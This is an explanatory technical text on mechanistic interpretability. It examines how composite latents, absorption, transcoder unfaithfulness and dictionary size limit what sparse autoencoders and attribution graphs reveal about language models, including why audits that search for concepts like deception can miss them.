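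Whether a graph of composite latents is adequate depends on the comparison it has to explain. It can explain why a model treats a red square differently from a blue circle, since the two differ in both colour and shape. It cannot explain why the colour component responds identically to a red square and a red circle, because the graphs for these two objects have no object latent in common and neither contains a node for red, the concept the objects share.

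## Whether traced circuits match the model's own computation

An attribution graph describes the language model accurately only if the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the model does, a property researchers call mechanistic faithfulness. Without this property, the graph can describe the transcoder's arithmetic correctly and still be wrong about the model.

### From describing activations to imitating a layer

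A transcoder is trained to predict the output of the layer it replaces from that layer's input, so researchers hoped its latents would match the layer's own steps more closely than an SAE's latents do.

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that moving from SAEs to transcoders made a more serious kind of error possible. If an SAE's latents are understandable and reconstruct the activations well, they validly describe what the activations contain, even if they make the computation awkward to follow. A transcoder's latents can be just as understandable and accurate but produce the output by a different mechanism from the model's, which may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

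The sparsity penalty can favour a transcoder mechanism that differs from the layer's own. If the layer handles an input with three units and a transcoder can produce the same output with one latent, the loss favours the single latent.

A transcoder for one layer can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it must match the model again after that layer. Olah compares this to sorting a list. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm.

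### The absolute-value example

Olah's toy layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One unit handles positive values and the other negative values, and no unit takes input from more than one number. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this layer recovered the true units almost exactly.

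Olah then repeated one input, p, in the data. It has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that fired on p and output p. The latents for the first three positions no longer fired on p.

In a simplified set of weights, for example, the new latent has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its activation to each of the first three outputs. The latent for the first number now has the input x₁ − x₂ − x₃ instead of x₁, and the other two change in the same way. Each of these three latents is still correct when the other two numbers are zero, but all three are inactive on p. The transcoder therefore needs one active latent for p, while the true layer needs three units.

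| First three inputs | True outputs | Transcoder's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (the repeated input) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0.9, 1 | 1, 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The last row shows that the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the true layer. Lowering the second input should lower only the second output, but it lowers all three. The difference appears in the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Each output of the true layer responds only to its own input, while each output of Olah's transcoder responded to all three inputs near p.

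The latent for p closely resembles the red-square latent. Its encoder activates it only when all three inputs are present, its decoder writes all three, and it lowers the sparsity penalty by replacing several active latents with one. The behavior of the three single-number latents resembles absorption, because they are inactive where a more specific latent is active in their place.

The error is worse than in an SAE, where a red-square latent groups two concepts that are both present in the activation. The transcoder's latent for p wrongly implies that the first output is 1 partly because of the second and third inputs. By the same standard, a red-square latent in a transcoder is unfaithful if the layer processes colour and shape separately, but can be faithful if the layer combines them. A latent for one repeated input can also be faithful if the model has memorised that input, but Olah's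 layer had no special unit for p.

These latents appeared when the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty was high enough. Olah mostly prevented them by also penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, though the single-number latents remained slightly distorted. Matching the Jacobians exactly may not be the right goal in a real model, because neurons that serve several concepts at once would blur the layer's Jacobian. Olah presents this work as preliminary, and the toy model shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how common it is.

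### When a circuit loses a step

The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used does not have to match the model one step at a time, because an early latent can supply a later layer's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that such a transcoder can represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

The demonstration uses a small network with four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer computes whether both results are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table. Four of them each fired on a different one of the four inputs for which the final result is true,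 and wrote that result directly into the second layer's output. Separate transcoders for the two layers preserved both steps of the computation.

Deleting the result of the first check would show the difference. When both checks succeed, this deletion changes the network's final answer from yes to no. The cross-layer graph predicts no change because it has no connection from that check to the answer.

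The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because writing to extra layers adds little to it. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty on a latent depends on its activation multiplied by the length of the vector formed by concatenating its decoder directions. Writing equally strongly to four layers makes this vector only twice as long as writing to one, since √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents would incur about four times the penalty of one. In a design that counts active latents, writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

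The cross-layer shortcut leaves out an intermediate result that the model computes, which could happen even if every latent stood for one concept. This differs from the failure of the latent for p, which merges inputs that a single layer keeps apart. Both failures can occur together, as in the example, where each of the four lookup latents combines all four inputs.

Real models show possible signs of the shortcut. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen latents when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the model itself contains that chain, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

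In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B distribute 360 active latents freely among the layers. Through most of the middle of the model, layers that were harder to reconstruct received more latents. But the third layer received 13.8 on average although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues link the early excess to how easily early latents can write to later layers. Shortcuts would produce this excess, but so would concepts that the model computes early and then carries forward, which a single early latent can fairly describe.

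The two kinds of transcoder can also give different accounts of what a model is doing. When Gemma 2 2B continued a well-known software licence with the word "sell", separate transcoders for each layer showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs contributing to the answer, while the cross-layer graph suggested almost pure memorisation. The true circuit is unknown, so nobody can be certain which account is wrong.

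### Testing faithfulness in real models

Error nodes make an attribution graph always match the model's activations exactly on the prompt under study, so the match is no evidence that the graph captures the model's mechanism. A better test is whether the graph predicts how the model responds to a change.

Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The average rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in its replacement. For an 18-layer research model, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful on this measure.

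Some successful interventions are only weak evidence that a traced circuit matches the model's own computation. With the attention patterns frozen, changing a latent will almost certainly change its direct targets as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the indirect effects are a real test. Suppressing a red-square latent would reliably affect the latents it connects to, whether or not the model treats "red square" as a unit.

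Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the MLPs. Some transcoder latents closely match a single MLP neuron in both encoder and decoder, and in Gemma 3 4B these latents accounted for most of the agreement between the two Jacobians. In the later layers, a Jacobian computed from only the most active neurons matched the MLP's at least as well as the full transcoder's did.

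In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 94 per cent of the neuron-like latents had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. The others are the natural place to look for artificial composites, though some may represent concepts the model spreads over many neurons.

For 76 per cent of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder latent whose strongest example contained the phrase, while almost no neuron passed the same check. A phrase latent combines two words, but the model may also recognise the phrase by using many neurons together. The average Jacobian results don't show whether it does so for a particular latent.

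### The "during" test and supernodes

In the "during" test by Ameisen and colleagues, no latent fired on all twelve prompts, and latents became less general as the transcoder grew. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku ranged from 300,000 to 30 million latents, and the larger ones still did better on the usual measures of quality, with lower reconstruction error and better interpretability scores.

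The test recorded only which latents fired, so it cannot show whether they are composites or represent narrower concepts. If they are composites, their decoder directions should share a component that promotes "during". Removing only that component should make the word less likely on all twelve prompts and leave the rest of the context intact.

A smaller transcoder might have more general latents, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead group related latents into supernodes. The latents in a group may fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar connections, depending on what matters for the prompt. They prefer to group latents that promote each other and affect later latents in the same direction. They also tried clustering latents automatically, by decoder direction or by connections, but no automatic method covered all the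 groupings they needed.

In the simplified graph, an edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the input that latents in the target group receive from the source group. Latents that get most of their input from their own group have less weight. A researcher can then follow one path instead of the full graph's dozens of small ones, and can suppress a whole group at once.

Grouping latents into supernodes repairs feature splitting on a single prompt, but it takes a lot of work and hides differences between the latents. The group for Michael Jordan, for example, included a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". Different latents from the same category may be active on another prompt, so a supernode from one prompt is weak evidence of a general mechanism. Grouping also cannot divide a composite latent such as "red square" into its parts.

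### Addition, and a test for real combinations

The "6 plus 9" latents look like composites, but addition requires the model to combine the two digits. Ameisen and colleagues tested this part of the circuit on 36 + 59 by setting groups of latents to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the latents for either final digit also suppressed the "6 plus 9" latents and the later latents for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of the sum's rough size mostly intact. With the "ends in 6" group suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though the final digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" group did not fit this pattern exactly, since Haiku answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

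These experiments show that Haiku computes the final digit and the rough size of a sum along largely separate paths. They do not by themselves show that "6 plus 9" is a real combination, because suppressing even an artificial composite would remove the information it carries. A more decisive intervention would remove only what depends on the pair and keep each digit's separate contribution.

Let g be what the model's own MLP writes for a pair of final digits, with everything else in the sum unchanged. On a prompt with 6 and 9, a researcher would replace the MLP's output with

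g(6, 8) + g(7, 9) − g(7, 8)

The four-way comparison can be turned into an intervention by replacing the MLP's output for 6 and 9 with the output it would produce if the two digits contributed independently. If the MLP handles colour and shape separately, the equivalent replacement for a red square changes nothing, so the "red square" latent reflects the dictionary and not the MLP.

For addition, if the MLP has one direction for each final digit of the sum, the replacement is v₄ + v₆ − v₅. This removes the correct digit, 5, and promotes 4 and 6, so the model should get the last digit wrong. If the model spreads the calculation over several layers, the researcher would have to replace each layer's output.

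A wrong answer would show that the model combines the digits and uses the result, but "6 plus 9" might still not be one of the model's own units. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues mention, found that language models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, like positions on a clock face. The result of combining such patterns also wouldn't split into a sum of separate contributions. The "6 plus 9" latent could then be one small part of a smoother calculation, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their latents may not be the simplest way to divide up that calculation.

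### Whether circuits recur across examples

A circuit for a task should use many of the same units from one example to the next, and removing it should hurt performance on that task more than on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples per task. In their main setting, each example's circuit contains the 10 per cent of units with the highest estimated effect, and the task's circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these circuits.

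They repeated the work with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. The table compares these with two other kinds of unit in the same model. Overlap is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The last column shows how much more accuracy the model lost when they removed a task's own circuit than when they removed another task's, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| Units in the circuit | Overlap | Extra loss |
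|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | about 0 |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Much like neurons, SAE latents formed circuits that were specific to their tasks but varied a lot between examples. The main exception was addition, where the overlap was 41 per cent for latents and 4 per cent for neurons.

Composite latents could cause low overlap between examples. If a task involves red objects in ten equally common shapes, a "red" latent would appear in every example, but composite latents for each red shape would appear in only a tenth of the examples each. None would reach the threshold of half the examples, so the task's circuit would contain no latent for red. Overlap can also be low because the examples require different concepts. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names,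 which vary between examples. Removing the 256 latents that recurred in this task left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

Li and Subramani also tried SAEs four times as large on three tasks. Overlap barely changed on two and fell slightly on addition. If splitting into ever narrower combinations were the main cause of low overlap, we would expect a larger drop. This does not contradict the "during" test, which covered a much wider range of dictionary sizes and used cross-layer transcoders, which Li and Subramani did not test.

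### Tracing a known mechanism again

A traced circuit is easier to check when researchers already know part of the mechanism. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traced the same task with a cross-layer transcoder.

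The method found relevant latents without the specially designed interventions of the original study. Several promoted larger numbers, and many resembled the known neurons, but the match was incomplete. One of the most influential latents promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and it promoted years up to about 30. A third contributed only when the starting year was 11.

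Each narrow latent looks like an entry in a lookup table, pairing a range of starting years with a range of answers. Since single neurons show the broader "greater than" pattern, the transcoder may have split one general comparison into special cases, as a composite dictionary would. However, Goodfire selected the latents using only the prompt about 1711, which makes such cases more likely to appear. It suggests that other prompts would reveal similar latents for other ranges.

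The "11 only" latent was also broader than it seemed. In ordinary text, it fired before numbers under 30 in dates, timestamps and technical specifications, with no consistent link to 11. Goodfire measured each latent's direct contribution to the possible answers but did not suppress the latents to see how the completions changed. The replication therefore shows that circuit tracing can find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but not whether GPT-2 compares years using these ranges.

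## Why the number of latents is not the number of concepts

The size of a dictionary can be mistaken for a count of the concepts a model represents. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had identified "how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet", one of its language models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it natural to suppose that many of the 34 million units behind that announcement correspond to concepts, though some may correspond to whole propositions or to properties of the model itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

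Researchers choose the number of latents before training starts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes this number from the unknown number of features in the model.

### Sixty concepts and six thousand latents

Suppose a model represents objects that each have one of 20 colours, one of 30 shapes and one of 10 sizes. These 60 concepts again have perpendicular directions of length 1. All the dictionaries in the table reconstruct every object exactly.

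| What each latent stands for | Latents | Active per object | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour, one shape or one size | 60 | 3 | 3.00 |
| A colour and size together, or one shape | 230 | 2 | 2.41 |
| A shape and size together, or one colour | 320 | 2 | 2.41 |
| A colour and shape together, or one size | 610 | 2 | 2.41 |
| A full combination, such as "large red square" | 6,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

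Someone who counted latents could report anything from 60 to 6,000 concepts for the same model, and the sparsity penalty favours the largest figure.

Counting the latents in the largest dictionary gives 6,000 concepts instead of 60, yet none of the 60 basic concepts has a latent of its own. Red, for example, is split among 300 latents, one for each combination of the 30 shapes and 10 sizes. The count also depends on the data. If only 1,500 of the combinations of colour, shape and size ever occurred, 1,500 latents would be enough, although the model would still have 60 concepts.

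Adding up the latents in several dictionaries makes the problem worse. He and colleagues trained separate SAEs at three positions in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The larger SAEs have about 65,000 latents each, or 5.5 million in total for one small model, but a concept that the model carries from layer to layer could appear in dozens of these dictionaries. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) makes the same point about a public collection of 78 SAEs for another model.

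### How SAE stitching works

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test whether the extra latents in a larger SAE carry new information. They used their eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, they could add a latent from one SAE to the reconstruction of another.

1. Take a latent from the larger SAE and add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction.
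2. Measure the reconstruction error. If it falls, the latent is "novel", because it supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now writes it twice, so the latent is a "reconstruction latent".
3. Add all the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
4. Match the reconstruction latents with similar latents in the smaller SAE, and swap each group of old latents for the corresponding new ones.

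These steps gradually turn the smaller SAE into the larger one.

There are too many combinations to test, so Leask and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each new latent's decoder direction and the closest one in the smaller SAE. They classed the latent as novel if the similarity was below 0.7. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the error.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 at other times. On average, the 657 novel latents showed a similar pattern.

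Adding the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent. The larger SAE's error is 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for about half the difference. This is good evidence that the smaller SAE lacked some information altogether, which is what Leask and colleagues set out to show.

### Why 657 is not a count of new concepts

A latent can count as novel without containing a new concept. Suppose the smaller SAE is the factored dictionary with 60 latents, and the larger one has a latent for "large red square". That latent's direction is (v_large + v_red + v_square)/√3, which has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of its three parts, so the shortcut would class it as novel, along with the other 5,999 combinations. Measuring the error directly would correctly show that none of them are novel, because the smaller SAE already reconstructs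 every object exactly.

The direct test can also fail. Suppose the smaller SAE has a latent for each colour, each size and each shape except "hexagon". The larger SAE has 200 latents for hexagons, one for each combination of colour and size. All 200 have a similarity of 0.58 with their closest matches, so the shortcut counts 200 novel latents for one new concept, while the direct test counts none. On a large red hexagon, the smaller SAE reconstructs "large" and "red" but misses "hexagon", for a squared error of 1. Adding the latent for large red hexagons supplies "hexagon" but also adds "large" and "red" a second time, which raises the error to 2.

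The shortcut can also miss a new concept. If a latent's direction is 0.8 "red" plus 0.6 "shiny", and the smaller SAE has "red" but not "shiny", the latent's 0.8 similarity to "red" makes it a reconstruction latent, so "shiny" is not counted.

The count also depends on the threshold. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 separated novel latents from reconstruction latents better than 0.7 did. At 0.4, "large red square" would no longer be novel. Some apparent novelty also comes from chance differences between training runs. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents were reconstruction latents, so the other 6 per cent would count as novel even though neither SAE was larger.

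### The completeness tests on Claude 3 Sonnet

Stitching compares one dictionary with another. In an earlier study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked which concepts from a list of known ones had a latent. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use.

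For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would fail for Feynman, but would just pass with "especially Richard Feynman" added.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. They also tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have a latent. In all three SAEs, the chance reached 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest SAE, that is a little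 rarer than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion latents in use.

The rule explains why a larger dictionary has more latents for rare concepts, but these latents could represent either rarer combinations of old concepts or new concepts. Templeton and colleagues saw signs of both. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest, while a group of latents about earthquakes had no counterpart in the smallest.

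The test cannot distinguish a composite latent from a pure one, because it accepted latents for a subset of the concept. A "large red square" latent could pass as a latent for "red", so a dictionary with all 6,000 combinations could score 100 per cent on the 60 basic concepts without having a latent for any of them alone.

A factored dictionary would fail a test that looks for a "large red square" latent, even though it represents those objects perfectly. Templeton and colleagues similarly point out that a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still identify it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the information, and even weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

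### Whether a complete list exists

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They conclude that no SAE size provides such a set. In their view, stitching shows that small SAEs are incomplete, and meta-SAEs show that the latents of large ones can be divided. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied across the eight data sets in which they used single latents to detect properties. They say that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

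Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a basic list of features and that larger SAEs recover more of it. They assume that a model builds each representation from at most K of M features. They prove that no dictionary can reproduce every representation exactly with fewer than K active latents, and that a dictionary with fewer than M latents must sometimes use at least 2K.

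The example with 6,000 latents needs one active latent where the factored dictionary needs three, but it does not contradict the proof because it does not meet the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that every set of K features can occur together, in freely varying strengths. In the example, no object has two colours and every concept has the same strength. If colour, shape and size varied separately in strength, one latent could not reproduce every large red square. Much of the disagreement depends on how freely concepts combine in real activations.

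Peng and colleagues also prove a "recovery principle". If the number of active latents is set correctly and any two features sometimes occur apart, a dictionary too small for all M features still recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. If the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n², a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 features, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

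### Where the two positions disagree

Leask and colleagues expect larger SAEs to contain more composite latents. But Peng and colleagues expect composites, which they call "molecules", to break up once a dictionary has enough latents and enough of them can be active together. Suppose the concepts are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with two latents learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so it loses the separate "pet" latent. With three latents, it can learn each concept separately, so the "pet" latent should return.

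Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. One of the clearest results was for words starting with "a" in the Gemini model. The table shows, for each prefix, the share of words on which the SAE's best "a" latent fired.

| Latents in the SAE | ab- | ap- | as- | ah- |
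|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead, and their directions included a component of "a". In the largest SAE, a general "a" latent again fired on nearly all the words, alongside latents for the narrower prefixes.

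The smaller SAEs in this series allowed 32 active latents per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. This suggests that the general latent vanished because too few latents could be active at once. Having too few active latents may also explain the composites that Leask and colleagues found, since their dictionaries grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

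Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary has no nested latents applies to a loss that penalises total activation. Peng and colleagues only limited how many latents could be active, so their SAEs gain nothing by using fewer than the limit, and the proof does not rule out the return of a general latent. Their largest Gemini SAE had 114,762 pairs in which a narrow latent usually fired together with a broader one, such as "potatoes" with "food". Dorrell's other result, that a wide enough dictionary has a latent for every distinct direction in the data, assumes roughly one latent for every pair of data points, or about 4 quadrillion latents for the 90 million texts that Peng and colleagues used.

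A second prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. The table shows the results for the Gemini model, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. The middle column compares two SAEs of the same size that differ only in their random starting point.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in a second run | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
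| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

The number of latents that persisted grew from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. But almost half of the latents in the 32,768-latent SAE had no match even in a second SAE of the same size, so the full list of latents is far from unique.

Some of the matches may be composites, because "red" has a similarity of 0.71 with "red square" and would just pass. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when latents fire, and required a correlation of at least 0.7. With three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, "red" and "red square" have a correlation of only 0.5 and would fail. On this stricter test, 60 per cent of the latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents persisted, as did 66 per cent of those in the corresponding SAE for the Nvidia model, so the result doesn't depend on matches like the one between "red" and "red square".

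SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15 per cent.

These results make it hard to argue that larger dictionaries only split latents more finely, but the persistent latents may still be divisible. Peng and colleagues broke down the latents of smaller SAEs using the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for the basic features, which assumes that those latents are not composites themselves. All their evidence comes from embedding models, while Leask and colleagues studied activations inside language models. In the Matryoshka study described earlier, which also used language models, meta-SAEs explained more of an ordinary dictionary as the dictionary grew.

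A direct test would be to train SAEs of increasing size on one language model, once with a fixed number of active latents and once with a number that rises with SAE size, and then train a meta-SAE on each. If the atomic theory is right, the share that the meta-SAE explains should eventually fall in the series where the number of active latents rises. If the share keeps rising in both series, that would support Leask and colleagues.

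### Whether concepts can be counted

Even if the atomic theory is right, it does not determine how many features a model has. Peng and colleagues treat this number, M, as unknown and probably very large. The number of persistent latents is a better guide to M than the size of the dictionary, but it includes only features common enough to recover and depends on the threshold for a match.

Grindrod asks whether features can be counted at all, since there is always another direction between any two and the space therefore puts no limit on the number of features. Grindrod argues that meanings can still be separate, because nobody would expect a meaningful concept halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", two latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

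That reply works less well for properties that vary continuously. If a model represents hue as a circle, it has no definite number of colours. A dictionary could divide the circle among 20 latents or 200. Using 200 latents would reconstruct the circle more accurately, but it wouldn't show that the model has 180 more concepts.

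## How a search for a concept can miss it

Before deciding whether a model is safe to use, auditors may search it for particular concepts, such as deception or bias against a group. With an SAE, the obvious way is to look for a latent that represents the concept. This can fail when the concept occurs only inside composite latents, because no latent represents it alone.

### How an auditor searches a dictionary

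A large dictionary has too many latents to read one by one, so auditors usually start by searching the automatic labels for a word such as "deception". They then read the passages that activate each matching latent most strongly.

With labelled examples, the auditor can instead rank all the latents by how well they predict the concept. *SAEBench* ranks them by the difference between a latent's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Another common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall:

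F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a dictionary has latents for deception in poker, in diplomacy and in insurance claims, but none for deception in general. If the insurance latent is labeled "insurance claims", a search for "deception" won't find it. If it is labeled "deception", an auditor will find it but may mistake it for a detector of deception in general.

The usual check on labels can miss that a label is too broad. *SAEBench* mixes four passages that activate the latent with ten random ones, and a language model uses the label to pick out the four. Random passages rarely involve deception, so the label "deception" could score almost perfectly for a latent that fires only on insurance fraud.

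Reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly doesn't help either. All of them would involve deception, so the latent's precision would look excellent, but the auditor would not see the lies about poker hands on which the latent failed to fire.

### A concept spread over 20 contexts

Ranking fails for a different reason. Suppose a concept occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens, spread evenly over 20 contexts, and the dictionary has one composite latent for each context. Each latent fires only on the 50 occurrences in its context.

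| Latents used together | Occurrences found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 5% | 0.095 |
| 5 | 250 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 500 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

A search for the best single latent would probably reject all 20. A latent for money that fires 10,000 times, including 600 times on occurrences of the concept, has a precision of only 6 per cent, but its F1 score of 0.11 ranks it above all of them. Ranking by the difference in average activation makes the gap larger. If the money latent has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, its average is about 0.59 higher on occurrences of the concept than elsewhere. For a composite latent with an activation of 1.41 on 5 per cent of the occurrences, the difference is 0.07.

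A linear probe, which is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold, avoids this problem. Suppose each occurrence of the concept adds a component of size 1 along the concept's direction, and the contexts' directions are perpendicular to it. For a probe along the concept's direction, the weighted sum is then 1 on every occurrence and 0 elsewhere, so the probe finds all 1,000.

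The dictionary still represents the concept. Each composite latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 along the concept's direction when it fires, so the same probe would work on the SAE's reconstruction. The probe also helps to find the latents, because all 20 decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the probe.

A single-latent search has the most trouble finding a concept whose occurrences are spread evenly over many contexts. If half of the occurrences fell in one context, the latent for that context would have an F1 score of 0.67, and the auditor would probably notice it.

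Experiments on real models are consistent with the example but don't isolate the cause. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Probes that used more latents did better, but on average they still did worse than probes on the model's raw activations. When the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, a probe on SAE latents won on only 14 of them. Composite latents would spread a concept across several latents, which would explain why using more of them helped. But SAEs also lose information in reconstruction, and some of the tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, probably don't correspond to one concept.

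### General latents with gaps

Absorption causes a milder failure of recall, because a general latent exists but doesn't fire on some instances of its concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once these have their own latents.

If a general latent covered 18 of the 20 contexts, its recall would be 90 per cent and its F1 score 0.95. An auditor would find it easily and might use it as a monitor without knowing it never fires in the other two contexts. If there were 20 full conjunctions instead, the auditor would be more likely to find nothing.

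Chanin and colleagues used first letters to study absorption because every word's first letter is known. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations, then found the latent whose encoder was most similar to each probe. The latent for words starting with S, which does not fire on "short", had an F1 score of 0.81. Scores varied widely between SAEs, but none matched the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

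To measure absorption, the researchers took words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's own latents. They then estimated how much removing each active latent would affect the model's spelling of the word. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

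Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably understates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the letter or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

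### How SAEBench scores absorption

*SAEBench* replaces the removal step with a calculation that works at any layer. Let M be the total that the letter's main latents contribute along the probe direction, and A the total from other latents with a positive contribution. If M is smaller than the activation's own component along that direction, the score for the word is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

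Otherwise the score is 0. For "short", where the main latent contributes nothing, the score is 1. If the main latents contributed 3 and the others 5, the score would be 0.625, so it counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. The final figure is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. The published settings require no minimum similarity to the probe, so small accidental overlaps between directions can also raise the score.

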